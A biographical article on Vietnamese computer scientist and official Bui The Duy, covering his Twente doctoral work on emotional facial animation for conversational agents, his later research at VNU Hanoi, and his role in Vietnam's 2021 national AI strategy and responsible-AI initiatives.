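# Bui The Duy: from computer science to Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology and the presidency of VNU Hanoi

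## Education and doctoral research on animated faces, 1995–2004

Bui The Duy, born in 1978, is a Vietnamese computer scientist and government official who has headed Vietnam National University, Hanoi (VNU Hanoi) since 31 March 2026. After a doctorate in the Netherlands, he taught at VNU Hanoi, where he founded a laboratory for human-machine interaction and ran the information technology faculty of one of its member universities. The biography VNU (2026) published on his appointment also lists posts as director of the Vietnam Youth Academy and chief of the office of the Ministry of Science and Technology. He was a deputy minister there from April 2018 to January 2026 and then briefly a vice president of the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology. Vietnamese usage refers to people by their given name, which comes last, so he is called Duy, but his research papers appear under his family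 name, Bui.

VNU Hanoi is a group of member universities and schools under a single head, the *Giám đốc*, whom the Prime Minister appoints. The English title is President, though some sources write "Director". Duy taught at one of the members, the University of Engineering and Technology (UET). The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) makes national research policy, and on 1 March 2025 it absorbed most of the Ministry of Information and Communications. The Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology (VAST) is a government research body separate from MOST. The Prime Minister also appoints deputy ministers ("vice ministers" in some translations), several of whom serve under each minister. Officials can hold party rank alongside these state posts. Vietnam is a one-party state, and the Communist Party's national congress elects a Central Committee. Duy has sat on the 13th and 14th Central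 Committees as an alternate member, which means without full voting rights.

### Schooling and scholarships

Duy went to the High School for Gifted Students in Natural Sciences in Hanoi. While there, he competed in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for secondary-school pupils. According to VNU, he won bronze medals in the Netherlands in 1995 and in Hungary in 1996.

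At the 1995 International Olympiad in Informatics in Eindhoven, 210 pupils from 51 countries competed for a maximum of 200 points, according to the olympiad's own statistics. The 54 bronze medallists scored at least 88 but less than the 120 needed for silver. The 1996 olympiad in Veszprém had 220 contestants from 57 countries, and its 52 bronze medallists scored at least 103 but less than the 150 needed for silver. In each year 56 contestants took gold or silver, so a bronze medallist ranked roughly in the second quarter of a field that national teams had already selected. The statistics do not include the winners' names, so they do not confirm Duy's medals. The evidence for those is VNU's biography and two Vietnamese news profiles from 2009, both of which mention two "third prizes".

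According to one of those profiles, SGGP's *Country's youngest associate professor inspires a nation*, he came first in the national informatics contest in 1996. He was then admitted without an entrance examination to the mathematics and informatics faculty of VNU Hanoi's natural science school. He soon left for Australia on a full scholarship from its government, and SGGP reports that he finished a bachelor's and a master's degree there in three years, half the usual time.

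Duy went to the University of Wollongong in Australia on a scholarship for graduate studies, according to *Picture is worth a thousand words*, an undated interview in U-Today, the campus newspaper of the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands. This fits his master's degree. He probably took his bachelor's there too, given the three years, but the interview does not confirm it. SGGP and VNU do not name the Australian university. Duy said that after graduating he searched the internet for computer science positions, came across Twente, liked what he read and applied.

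His degree from Twente was a doctorate, though Vietnamese press accounts disagree. DTiNews's *At 31 years old, meet the youngest associate professor in Vietnam*, from November 2009, reports that he won a Dutch scholarship for a master's degree and held "a bachelor and master degree" at 26, although it has already given him a master's from Australia. SGGP reports that he won a Dutch government scholarship for a PhD, completed it a year faster than average and had a doctorate at 26. VNU also reports that he defended a doctoral dissertation at that age. Sources from outside Vietnam confirm the doctorate. U-Today interviewed him as a second-year PhD student, and *Intelligent Expressions of Emotions* (Ochs, Niewiadomski and colleagues, 2005) lists his *Creating Emotions And Facial Expressions For Embodied Agents* as a 2004 PhD thesis from Twente's computer science department. The Dutch master's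 in DTiNews therefore looks like a writing or translation error.

Neither that citation nor the Vietnamese profiles name his supervisors. His regular co-authors included Anton Nijholt and Dirk Heylen of the University of Twente. Nijholt had founded Twente's Human Media Interaction research group and led it until he retired in 2011, according to the university's profile of him. Heylen is now professor of socially intelligent computing there. Mannes Poel, also at Twente, joined them on several papers.

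### From an event to an expression

Duy's thesis was about embodied conversational agents, which are computer characters with a face or a body that talk with users. He told U-Today that websites of the day offered text or a picture, and that a character who talked back with human expressions would be more fun. He saw uses from education to e-commerce. Such a character needs something to trigger its emotions, a way to turn them into facial expressions, and a face that moves quickly enough to keep up with a conversation. Duy worked on each problem in a separate paper and combined the results in a framework named Obie. *Emotions and facial expressions for conversational agents* (Bui, Heylen and colleagues, 2005) describes its parts as a face model, a muscle model, an emotion model, a mapping from emotions to expressions, and a method for combining facial movements over time.

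Duy's approach followed good practice for the early 2000s, when researchers wrote knowledge into programs by hand, mostly as rules taken from psychology and anatomy. Many present-day systems instead use three-dimensional scans and recordings of real people to learn how speech and emotion deform a face. No step in Duy's system learned facial expressions from data, but a programmer could inspect every step.

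Following one event through the chain shows how it works. *Building embodied agents that experience and express emotions* (2004), which the Twente researchers presented at a computer animation conference in Geneva, cast Obie as a football supporter. In this example, Obie's team leads by one goal with five minutes left, and the opponents equalise. The numbers and arithmetic below illustrate the kind of calculation each stage performs and do not come from Duy's papers.

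The first stage is ParleE, the emotion model that Duy, Heylen, Poel and Nijholt published in 2002. It is an appraisal model, a program that computes a character's emotions from what an event means for the character's goals. A goal in a football match, for example, pleases one supporter and upsets another because they want different teams to win. The approach comes from psychology, where Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins had set out an influential version in 1988.

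ParleE made this judgment with a probabilistic planning algorithm, which searches for sequences of actions that could lead to a goal and estimates how likely they are to succeed, given that actions may fail. An event matters to the extent that it changes this estimate. Suppose Obie's goal is for his team to win, with a weight of 0.8 out of 1. If the equaliser cuts the chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.15, multiplying the drop of 0.75 by the weight gives sadness with an intensity of 0.6.

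The agent also learns from past experience, which shapes what it expects. If Obie has found that these opponents score late in one match out of five, their late goal is fairly unexpected, and his surprise might be 0.8. ParleE modelled personality and motivational states too, which change how the agent experiences an emotion. A placid Obie's sadness might be 0.3, compared with 0.6 for an excitable one. The output at this stage is a number for each emotion, before any animation.

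**Fuzzy rules.** The second stage turns those numbers into muscle contractions. Duy had worked on this stage first. *Generation of Facial Expressions from Emotion Using a Fuzzy Rule Based System* (Bui, Heylen and colleagues, 2001) expressed psychologists' observations of human faces as rules for six emotions: sadness, happiness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Duy described these to U-Today as emotions "said to be universal", linked to the same expressions across cultures. His caution was justified, since psychologists were already disputing that claim in the 1990s. The rules depend on the claim to some extent, because a viewer who links different expressions to these emotions would misread the face.

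Fuzzy rules are if-then rules that work on degrees, such as "rather sad", in place of yes or no. The reason for using them is smoothness. If a program had one face for sadness below 0.5 and another for sadness above it, Obie's expression would jump as his mood crossed the line. A fuzzy system lets both descriptions apply at once, each to some degree. Sadness of 0.6 might count as "medium" to a degree of 0.75 and as "high" to a degree of 0.25. Suppose one rule contracts the muscle that pulls down the corner of the mouth to 0.4 when sadness is medium, and another contracts it to 0.8 when sadness is high. The system weighs the two:

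0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5

The muscle contracts to half its full strength. If sadness rises from 0.6 to 0.62, the weights shift slightly, and so does the mouth. The authors paid particular attention to displaying continuous changes in intensity smoothly.

Obie is surprised as well as sad, and blends of two emotions are harder. Duy's system had a separate set of rules for each pair of emotions, as Bevacqua, Mancini and colleagues later described in *An expressive ECA showing complex emotions*. A rule for sadness with surprise could therefore keep the raised brows of surprise and the lowered mouth of sadness. Averaging the two faces can cancel the features by which a viewer would recognise either emotion. For example, if one emotion raises the brows and another lowers them, the average leaves them at rest. Six emotions make fifteen pairs, so somebody has to write fifteen sets of rules by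 hand, and adding a seventh emotion would require six more.

**Movement over time.** The chain so far produces a single expression, but a talking face constantly changes from one movement to the next and often makes several at once. In *Combination of Facial Movements on a 3D Talking Head*, Bui, Heylen and Nijholt (2004) sorted movements by purpose into channels, such as one for displays of emotion and another for conversational signals like raising the eyebrows to stress a word. They wrote that no suitable method yet existed for integrating all these movements.

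Their scheme first joins successive movements within a channel, one muscle at a time, so that each flows into the next. Obie was smiling before the equaliser, so his smile muscles relax gradually while the muscles that lower the mouth begin to pull. Without this step, his face might snap from the smile to the sad expression. The scheme then merges the channels and handles conflicts between muscles. If Obie shouts "No!", his lips have to round for the vowel while sadness pulls their corners down and back, and the two movements cannot both happen in full. One solution would be to reduce the sad muscle from 0.5 to 0.3 during the vowel and then return it to 0.5.

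**The face.** The last stage moves the skin. Duy built on a model that Keith Waters had published in 1987, which treats the face as a mesh of points and each muscle as a force that pulls on the points near it. In outline, a skin point *p* moves to

*p* + *k* · *a* · *r* · *u*

where *u* is the direction towards the place where the muscle attaches to the bone, and *k* is the strength of the pull. The factor *a* shrinks as the point lies further to the side of the muscle's line, and *r* depends on how far along the muscle it lies. Skin near the edge of the muscle's zone hardly moves. If full contraction displaces the skin by at most 10 millimetres, a contraction of 0.5 acting on a point near the corner of the mouth, with *a* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.8, moves it by 3.6 millimetres. With the placid Obie's sadness of 0.3, similar rules might contract the muscle to 0.25, and the same point would move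 1.8 millimetres. A difference in personality has become a difference in the droop of a mouth.

According to lecture notes on Waters' *A Muscle Model for Animating 3D Facial Expression*, the model is practical because a muscle's parameters stay consistent from one face to another, so an animator need not sculpt every expression again for each new character. In 2003, *Improvements on a simple muscle-based 3D face for realistic facial expressions* extended the model to generate bulges and wrinkles, since real skin folds when a muscle shortens beneath it and viewers read forehead furrows as part of the expression. It also improved how the model combines muscles that pull on the same patch of skin, because simply adding the pulls can move a point further than skin would stretch. Each refinement requires more computing time, so the paper added techniques to reduce the load. The project required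 real-time animation on a standard PC, because a character whose expressions appear slowly is of no use in a conversation.

Obie's speech relied on a much simpler method than his facial expressions did. *Building Embodied Agents That Experience and Express Emotions* describes a direct mapping from emotions to fragments of text, which the talking head then speaks. The research effort went into appraisal and expression rather than language.

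### Evidence and later use

The football paper demonstrates Obie passing through different emotions during a match and indicates how Obies with different personalities respond differently. This establishes that the parts work together and that changing the personality changes the outcome. It would take an experiment with viewers to find out whether they recognised Obie's emotions, or found him more convincing than a character with averaged expressions. The published abstracts of Duy's papers from these years mention no such experiment. The word "realistic", which they use of the expressions, is best taken as a design aim that the authors judged they had met. Studies with users were possible at the time. Bevacqua and colleagues cite work by Matthias Rehm and Elisabeth André in which people could tell an agent's felt emotion from a faked one.

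Bevacqua and colleagues, who were developing a talking head called Greta, distinguished Duy's fuzzy rules from the usual methods of mixing emotions. One of those methods, the Emotion Disc, spaces six expressions evenly around a circle with the neutral face at the centre. Each point on the disc represents a mixture of the two nearest expressions, and the mixture is more intense closer to the rim. Two other groups also computed new expressions by scaling or interpolating between basic ones. Duy's system instead used a set of rules to calculate muscle contractions from the intensities of the two emotions being mixed.

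The Greta researchers also went beyond it by dividing the face into eight areas and combining parts of different expressions, so that their agent could mask one emotion with another, or suppress or fake an emotion. Ochs and colleagues, who cite the thesis, also separated the emotion an agent feels from the one it displays, and used fuzzy logic to compute the blended face. In the football example, Obie shows what he feels. Duy's chain, as his papers outline it, had no stage for deciding whether to hide an emotion, as a supporter sitting among opposing fans might.

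Research on such characters continued at Twente and elsewhere. Heylen was still writing about it in *Multimodal Behavior Modeling for Socially Interactive Agents* (Pelachaud, Busso and Heylen, 2021), a chapter in a handbook on twenty years of the field. During his doctorate, Duy told U-Today that he looked forward to returning to Vietnam but had not decided between a university and industry. By the time Obie appeared at a conference in Wageningen in August 2005, Duy was affiliated with VNU Hanoi, and his next talking face was to speak Vietnamese.

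## Teaching and research at VNU Hanoi from 2004

Duy returned to Hanoi in 2004 to teach at UET, then called the College of Technology in English. He told DTiNews that he had always meant to come home after his studies to rejoin his relatives and share his experience. He had worked for two companies in his spare time while abroad. DTiNews and SGGP report that he turned down offers from foreign employers, though neither names the employers.

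His early projects in Hanoi included a Vietnamese talking face for human-machine interaction (2005–2006), which continued his thesis work, and a system for monitoring and tracking patients (2006). DTiNews credits him with 35 publications by November 2009. SGGP describes all 35 as journal articles, but most were probably conference papers, the usual way to publish in his field. His author page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *The Duy Bui*, lists no journal article before 2011, though dblp misses some Vietnamese journals.

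He also trained student teams for the International Collegiate Programming Contest, roughly the university counterpart of the olympiad he had entered at school. Teams of three share one computer and solve problems within a time limit. According to DTiNews, he told students that the internet held all the material they needed and that those who worked hard would win. The 2009 profiles do not include his teams' results.

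### Faculty head and associate professor

By November 2009 Duy had been deputy head of the networks department and was head of UET's Faculty of Information Technology. According to DTiNews, he became faculty head at 31. Hương Nha (2026), in *Appointment of Vice President of the Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology*, gives his date of birth as 9 May 1978, so he would have taken the post between May and November 2009. He still held it in March 2010, according to DTiNews' *Top young-achievers in Vietnam honoured*. VNU's biography gives no dates for the post, so he could have left at any time from then on.

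The State Professors' Board awarded him the title of associate professor on 20 November 2009, Vietnam's Teachers' Day. SGGP called him the youngest associate professor in the country so far. DTiNews made the same claim in its headline, but the article said only that he was the youngest in information technology that year. The narrower claim is safer, since headlines tend to lose qualifiers and neither outlet compared him with associate professors in other fields. VNU's 2026 biography mentions his age but does not claim a record. Duy played down the title, telling SGGP that academic ranks show what a person specialises in and do not make that person better than people in other fields.

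VNU Hanoi named him a Young Scientist in 2008. In March 2010 the central committee of the Ho Chi Minh Communist Youth Union chose him from 78 candidates as one of its ten outstanding young Vietnamese of 2009. He also won a Golden Globe, a prize for young people in information and communication technology, which VNU dates to 2006 and DTiNews to 2007. The earlier year is more likely because VNU gives the award's full name and field, while DTiNews mentions it only in passing. A ceremony in early 2007 would explain the other date, as the top-ten award was also presented the following year. The city of Hanoi seems to have honoured him twice, since SGGP's 2009 profile lists him among its ten outstanding young citizens and VNU dates his outstanding citizen award to 2011.

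### The laboratory and the PRIMA conference

VNU credits Duy with founding and heading the Human-Machine Interaction Laboratory. The VNU-UET Faculty of Information Technology's *Human-Machine Interface Laboratory* dates it to 2008 and names Le Thanh Ha as its current head, without saying who founded it. The laboratory does research and teaches undergraduates and postgraduates, and its fields include computer graphics, natural language processing and satellite images. Two of its lecturers, Ma Thi Chau and Ngo Thi Duyen, wrote papers with Duy from 2007 onwards.

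In October 2019, a year and a half after he became a deputy minister, a presentation by Ha titled HMI Laboratory still listed Duy as one of four professors and placed him with Chau and Duyen under human-machine interaction. The listing does not show how much time he was giving the laboratory by then.

Hanoi hosted PRIMA, the Pacific Rim conference on multi-agent systems, on 15–16 December 2008, the year the laboratory was founded. Multi-agent systems consist of many programs, each acting on its own goals and responding to the others. Duy edited the proceedings with Tuong Vinh Ho and Quang-Thuy Ha, and Springer published them. The volume includes a paper Duy co-wrote on dividing the agents of a large simulation among several computers.

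### What he worked on

dblp lists 41 conference papers and journal articles by Duy from 2007 to 2021, on a wide range of subjects. He is first author of five. Most of the others list a less senior colleague or a doctoral student first, which is common for the head of a laboratory.

| Subject | Years of papers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Talking faces and emotional speech | 2007–2015 | Making a character speak Vietnamese with feeling |
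| Agent for deaf users | 2007 | Presenting information in Vietnamese Sign Language |
| Handwriting | 2007–2008 | Recognising Vietnamese characters from the movement of a pen |
| Fingerprints | 2008 | Matching distorted prints and searching large collections |
| Agent simulation | 2008, 2010 | Modelling Vietnamese traffic and other large systems |
| Web pages and documents | 2008–2009 | Finding duplicates and separating articles from clutter |
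| Brain signals | 2010–2011, 2020 | Classifying electrical recordings from the scalp and cleaning them |
| Tutoring systems | 2010, 2017, 2021 | Predicting how a student will respond or perform |
| Faces from skulls | 2011–2012 | Estimating the face of an unidentified person |
| Fuzzy neural networks | 2012–2016 | Improving how networks store and recall patterns |
| Speech classification | 2016 | Identifying single spoken words |

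The work on faces followed most directly from the doctorate. For deaf users, Duy and two colleagues broke the gestures of Vietnamese Sign Language into graphical parts and devised a markup language to describe them, so that a three-dimensional character could assemble signs from written instructions. For hearing users, the character needed a Vietnamese voice. Adding emotion to such a voice is awkward because Vietnamese is tonal. The syllable *ma* means "ghost", "but" or "rice seedling" depending on pitch and voice quality. Anger and joy also change a speaker's pitch, so a synthesiser has to convey the mood without changing the word.

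In *A Study on Prosody of Vietnamese Emotional Speech* (2012), Ngo and Bui studied the acoustic features of sentences spoken in several styles, including happiness, cold anger and hot anger. In *A Vietnamese 3D Taking Face for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2015), they combined modules for emotional speech and facial expressions with a third that shaped the lips for each word and merged those movements with the expression. They tried the complete face as a football supporter, the role Duy had given Obie in Twente, but this time the character's voice also expressed emotion.

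### Rebuilding a face from a skull

The skull project also started from facial geometry and had a forensic aim. Ma Thi Chau entered the doctoral programme in 2007, with Duy and Tae-wan Kim as supervisors. A skull determines much of a face's shape, but the distance between bone and skin varies across the face and from person to person.

Ma, Nguyen and colleagues (2011), in *3D Facial Reconstruction System from Skull for Vietnamese*, learned the distances from CT scans of living Vietnamese people, which record both bone and skin. Their program related the thickness of soft tissue at each landmark to measurements of the skull. Given an unidentified skull, it could then estimate where the skin had been. In outline,

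skin point = *s* + *t* · *n*

where *s* is a landmark on the bone, *n* the direction straight outwards and *t* the predicted thickness. If the prediction for the chin were 11 millimetres, the skin of the chin would go 11 millimetres in front of the bone. The program then bends a template face to fit these points. Each landmark moves the surface around it, and the program blends their effects so that the skin between them stays smooth.

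Vietnam National University, Hanoi's *Information on Doctoral thesis of Fellows Ma Thi Chau* (2013) summarises the finished method, which begins with photographs of the skull. Small shifts while taking the pictures distort the digital model, and Ma's correction cut the errors by 13% to 36%. Her program also found the landmarks automatically. An earlier technique applied a three-dimensional mask of *n*³ cells at each of *N* positions throughout the scanned space, which takes on the order of *n*³*N* steps. Ma made one quick pass over all the positions and used the mask only on the *N′* that lay on the bone's surface:

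*N* + *n*³*N′*

For illustration, with a million positions, 10,000 of them on the surface, and a mask five cells wide, the count falls from 125 million to 2.25 million.

Ma used interpolation to estimate tissue thickness at landmarks that had no formula for it, which improved accuracy by 20%. The reconstructed faces differed from the real ones by 1.2 millimetres on average. That is close, but an average can hide larger errors at the nose and lips, where shape is hardest to infer from bone. It also does not measure whether a relative would recognise the person, which matters most in identification work, a use the thesis proposes. Duy co-authored seven of the eight publications connected with the thesis.

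### Finding the article on a web page

*A Fast Template-based Approach to Automatically Identify Primary Text Content* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that separates a web page's article from its menus and advertisements. A search engine that indexes them together will return the page for the wrong queries. The 2019 date comes from a later online posting. *Automatic Detection of Webpages that Share the Same Web Template* (2014) lists the paper as a 2009 work, from when Duy was running both the laboratory and the faculty.

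The group started from an existing program, ContentExtractor, which cuts pages from one website into small blocks and compares them. A block that recurs on many pages is probably a menu, while one that appears on a single page is probably part of an article. This works but is slow, because the program compares every block with those of all the other pages. It can also split sentences. If "House of Representatives" is a link inside a sentence, the program cuts it out as a separate block, and a search for "the US House of Representatives" fails.

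The Hanoi version does most of the comparing once, using 20 to 30 sample pages from a site. It finds where the articles appear and stores the location as a path through the page's code, such as HTML.BODY.TABLE.TR.P. On a new page, it reads only the blocks at those paths, in their original order. Some clutter appears at the same paths, so the program also stores examples of it and discards any block that resembles them.

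Nguyen and colleagues tested both programs on 1,773 pages from four Vietnamese and four English-language news sites. The new program was faster on all eight, by about 7% on VietNamNet and thirteenfold on Kenh14, and it halved the time per page on a typical site. Kenh14 had the most room for improvement because its pages averaged 500 blocks, each of which the old program compared with up to 247 others, or as many as 123,500 comparisons a page. The new one needed at most 46 × 26, or 1,196. The group reconstructed the old program themselves, so part of the difference could come from how they wrote it.

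For accuracy they used the F-measure, which combines recall (the share of the article that the program found) and precision (the share of its output that belonged to the article):

*F* = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

The new program's word scores matched or beat the old one's on every site, ranging from 0.958 to 1. The block score on CNN fell from 0.91 to 0.75, but the word score there stayed at 0.99, so the blocks the new program got wrong must have been short. Such errors matter little to a search engine.

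### Recognising words as pictures

In *Speech classification using SIFT features on spectrogram images*, Nguyen and Bui (2016) applied SIFT, a technique for recognising objects in photographs at any size, to speech. Their program turns a recording of one word into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. It then uses SIFT to find distinctive spots in the picture and describe the surroundings of each with 128 numbers. They reasoned that people say the same word faster or slower and higher or lower, much as photographs show the same object from nearer or farther away.

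To identify a new word, the program compares each of its spots with the most similar ones from the training recordings. Suppose the closest match from recordings of "ba" (three) is at distance 4, the closest from "bảy" (seven) is at 7, and the cut-off for a useful match is 10. The spot then adds 6 to the total for "ba" and 3 to the total for "bảy", and the program picks the word with the highest total. Recordings can have any number of spots, and adding a word to the vocabulary only requires storing more examples. Most methods of the time required inputs of equal size and had to be retrained to add a word.

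On six collections of recordings, the program identified 72.8% of spoken English letters, 96.2% of English digits, 96.9% of Vietnamese digits, 95% of eight Vietnamese words such as "café" and "hotel", 96.9% of Japanese vowels and all the samples of 20 Japanese words. It beat five standard classifiers by a wide margin when they used the same image features, but that comparison favoured the program because the features had to be converted to a fixed size for the other classifiers. With conventional sound features, the best of the five reached 99.5% on English digits and 97.2% on Japanese vowels, ahead of the program on both. The program still led on the other four collections.

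The score for letters was weak. Nguyen and Bui cite a system from the 1990s that recognised 97.3% of spoken letters, though not necessarily under the same conditions. They also describe the deep neural networks that were then advancing speech recognition, but did not test their method against one. The advantage of their method was that its vocabulary could be expanded easily. Accuracy on Vietnamese digits rose from 27% with a fifth of the training recordings to 97% with all of them, without restarting the training. The first author, Quang Trung Nguyen, was Duy's doctoral student. He went on to study speech recognition and production with self-organising neural networks in *Nhận dạng và sản xuất tiếng nói bằng mạng nơron* (Nguyễn, 2017).

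Duy also worked on learning without starting again in his papers with Nong Thi Hoa. Several concern Fuzzy ART, a network that sorts examples into groups without being given the right answers. It creates a new group when an example fits none of the old ones well enough, so it can learn new material without overwriting what it has already learned. Like the rules for Obie's face, the network uses degrees rather than only yes-or-no values.

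Duy's name continued to appear on research papers after he entered government. dblp lists nothing for 2018, and its entry for 2019 is the reposted web-page paper. A 2020 article, written with Ha and Hoang-Anh Nguyen, describes a neural network that removes traces of eye movements from brain recordings as they are made. In 2021 he published an evaluation of a tutoring program's student model, its running estimate of what a learner knows, with Hoang Tieu Binh and his former student Nguyen Quang Trung. He is the last author on both papers, a position computer scientists often give to a supervisor.

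## From the ministry's office to deputy minister, to February 2025

Duy moved from the university into government through two administrative posts. He was director of the Vietnam Youth Academy, which belongs to the Central Committee of the Ho Chi Minh Communist Youth Union, and Chief of Office of MOST. Hương Nha and VJST, a Vietnamese science journal, place both posts before April 2018 but give dates for neither. Duy was still running UET's information technology faculty in March 2010, so he held both posts between then and April 2018. Every account lists the academy first, so he probably held that post first.

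The Youth Union is the Communist Party's organisation for young people, and its academy trains youth officials. A ministry's office in Vietnam coordinates the departments, follows up on the minister's instructions and handles paperwork. Neither job was scientific, but a chief of office sees the work of the whole ministry.

The Prime Minister appointed Duy deputy minister on 12 April 2018, by Decision 398/QD-TTg, a month before his fortieth birthday. *Deputy Minister of Science and Technology appointed*, from the government news portal VGP, lists him as one of four deputies under Minister Chu Ngoc Anh. The newest of the four, Le Xuan Dinh, had joined in November 2019, according to the VnExpress reporter Vũ Tuân. Of the four, only Duy and Dinh were still deputies in early 2025, and Duy had served longer than either Dinh or Hoang Minh, who had arrived in November 2023.

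On 30 January 2021 the 13th National Party Congress elected Duy an alternate member of the Central Committee for the term 2021–2026. Four days earlier the Prime Minister had issued a national strategy for artificial intelligence that Duy had helped to prepare. He regularly discussed AI in his public speeches as deputy minister, even before the strategy existed.

### What he saw as the obstacles in 2019

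On 15 August 2019 Duy spoke in Hanoi at AI4VN, a yearly gathering of AI researchers, companies and officials that started in 2018 under MOST's direction. About 2,000 people attended over two days. According to VOV's *Vietnam faces challenges in developing AI* (2019), he said Vietnam's biggest challenges in AI were a shortage of resources and the small number of AI firms. He saw significant progress in recent Vietnamese products, but thought the country had a lot of work to do in training people and building data systems. Vietnam did not yet have a national AI strategy, and he pointed out that many powerful countries did.

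The two obstacles tend to worsen each other. Where few firms work on AI, specialists find few jobs and may leave the country or the field, and the lack of specialists makes it harder to start a firm. Hoang Minh Son, who headed the Hanoi University of Science and Technology, said at the same event that Vietnamese organisations and individuals were studying AI separately, without an ecosystem.

Duy also told Viet Nam News that "if Vietnam adopts AI, we would be a market for new technology." He may have been inviting investors or warning that Vietnam might end up only as a customer, but the quotation is too short to tell.

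### The national AI strategy

In September 2019 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, made AI a priority in a resolution on new industrial technologies. On 26 December the Prime Minister told MOST to draft a national strategy with other ministries. The best evidence of Duy's part in it is in the acknowledgements of *Towards a National Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Until the Year 2030* (2021), an analytical report that MOST prepared in 2020 while the strategy was taking shape. They list Duy first among the eight members of a steering committee. He probably chaired it, since he was a deputy minister, though the list does not give the members' roles. He was not on the 17-member editorial team, which included Ha Quang Thuy, apparently the colleague with whom he had edited the PRIMA proceedings. Duy therefore seems to have supervised the work while others drafted it.

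The team sorted Vietnam's position into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, then paired these to find policies. Some policies used strengths to seize opportunities, for example, and others used opportunities to make up for weaknesses. The team counted 35 countries that had AI plans or strategies by March 2019. They concluded that Vietnam was applying AI in several industries but that the scope and effect were still limited, which was close to Duy's view at AI4VN.

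The report's opening survey covers risk only briefly. One paragraph mentions "risks and downsides", calls for identifying the undesirable effects of AI products on the economy and society, and describes awareness of ethics and safety as an important part of any national strategy. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, the team also judged that general AI, able to match or surpass people on a wide range of problems, was not feasible in the near future.

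The Prime Minister issued the strategy on 26 January 2021 as Decision 127/QD-TTg. It aimed to make Vietnam a centre for AI innovation by 2030, both in the world and in ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The main targets were:

| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in ASEAN | Top 5 | Top 4 |
| Rank in the world | Top 60 | Top 50 |
| AI brands with a regional reputation | 5 | 10 |
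| National centres for big data and high-performance computing | 1 | 3 |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
| Open, connected data sets | No figure | 50 |
| Research and training institutions | 10 new or upgraded | At least 1 in ASEAN's top 20 |

The English translations disagree on one target for 2030. The government portal's version, *National Strategy On R&D and Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists ten renowned AI "centers". The version that MOST's High Technology Department published, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021), lists ten "brands". "Brands" must be right, because both versions give five brands as the target for 2025.

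The number of computing centres is easy to check, but a brand's reputation has no obvious threshold, and the targets do not specify a league table for the two rankings. Vietnamese accounts of progress have used the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In the 2023 index Vietnam came 59th of 193 countries and fifth of the ten in ASEAN, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam makes efforts to promote responsible AI development*. Those positions narrowly met both 2025 ranking targets two years early. However, the index assesses how ready governments are to use AI, while the strategy's targets refer to research, development and application across the country.

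Most of the ministry's own work under the strategy was to promote research. It had to invest in research groups and laboratories at public universities and run a national AI research programme that would also train postgraduates. The priorities included language processing, computer vision, robots and self-driving vehicles. Researchers were also to practise reverse engineering, taking existing technology apart to learn how to build it. The ministry also had to expand shared data collections, set up AI centres with private partners, and organise events and international exchanges.

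MOST's only legal task was to write rules on intellectual property in AI. The Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) was to write rules on data sharing, technical standards and "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a separate legal framework. The Ministry of Public Security was to cover privacy and human rights, and the Ministry of Justice was to cover legal liability. MOST's list of tasks had no item on ethics or safety.

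The ministry did not control the computing centres either. The Ministry of National Defence, the Ministry of Public Security and VAST were each to build one of the three planned for 2030. MOST's influence over such projects came from its role as coordinator. Other ministries and the provinces had to report to it by 15 December each year, and it reported to the Prime Minister. It was also to review progress up to 2025 and identify priorities for the next five years. In August 2026, Kim Loan (2026) reported in *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* that the government had approved a new strategy with a vision to 2045.

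The decision assigned these tasks to institutions, so Duy's title of deputy minister does not establish his share of the work. His recorded role after January 2021 was mainly to present the strategy, assess its progress and promote guidance on responsible AI.

### Presenting the strategy and judging its progress

Duy described the 2030 targets in VietnamPlus' *Vietnam looks to become AI hub in ASEAN by 2030*. The article, which mistakenly calls him "Minister", is undated but seems to be from late 2021, since it places the start of the COVID-19 pandemic nearly two years earlier. He also said that construction of the National Innovation Centre had begun at Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park, outside Hanoi. The centre was meant to support start-ups, which made it relevant to the shortage of firms he had described in 2019.

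He was more critical in VietNamNet's *Vietnam approaches AI early but deploys slowly*, which appears to date from 2023. Duy agreed with an official of the party's Central Economics Committee that Vietnam had taken up AI early and quickly. The evidence was mainly in policy: a Politburo resolution, a digital transformation strategy and the AI strategy. But he said that Vietnam was putting new technologies, especially AI, to use more slowly than the rest of the world, and that it needed to work on people, computing infrastructure, data, regulations and what he called ethical institutions.

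In his account, high-performance computing was unavailable because the country had no large computing centre, and AI-ready data was still limited. The strategy called for a centre by 2025. Training a large language model to write good Vietnamese takes both many processors working together for weeks and a great deal of Vietnamese text in a usable form. Without a computing centre, a university with good data would have to rent capacity, probably abroad, or settle for a smaller model.

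Tran Anh Tu, deputy director of MOST's High Technology Department, described similar gaps in the same article. He said the ministry had supported 100 AI-related tasks between 2016 and 2023, but Vietnam still lacked specialised training units and national AI research facilities, and its terms for attracting AI talent were unappealing. About halfway to the first set of targets, both Duy and Tu were saying publicly that results lagged behind the plans.

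### Ethics and responsible AI

Duy's fullest statements on ethics date from 2024. On 28 February he chaired a workshop on responsible AI with Nguyen Thi Que Anh, rector of VNU Hanoi's University of Law, according to that university's *Phát triển và ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo có trách nhiệm* (2024). The workshop was part of a project to write principles for Vietnam, supported by Aus4Innovation, an Australian government programme that had also supported publication of MOST's analytical report.

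VOVWORLD's *Vietnam considers regulations to promote AI ethics* almost certainly covers the same event, since it describes a Wednesday conference on the subject in Hanoi, and 28 February was a Wednesday. Duy said there that Vietnam was preparing regulations based on other countries' experience and UNESCO's principles. He said ethical AI would need engineers and scientists to work with MOST, MIC and the Ministry of Public Security. He listed personal data, copyright and other intellectual property, labour productivity, the environment and social security as needing protection.

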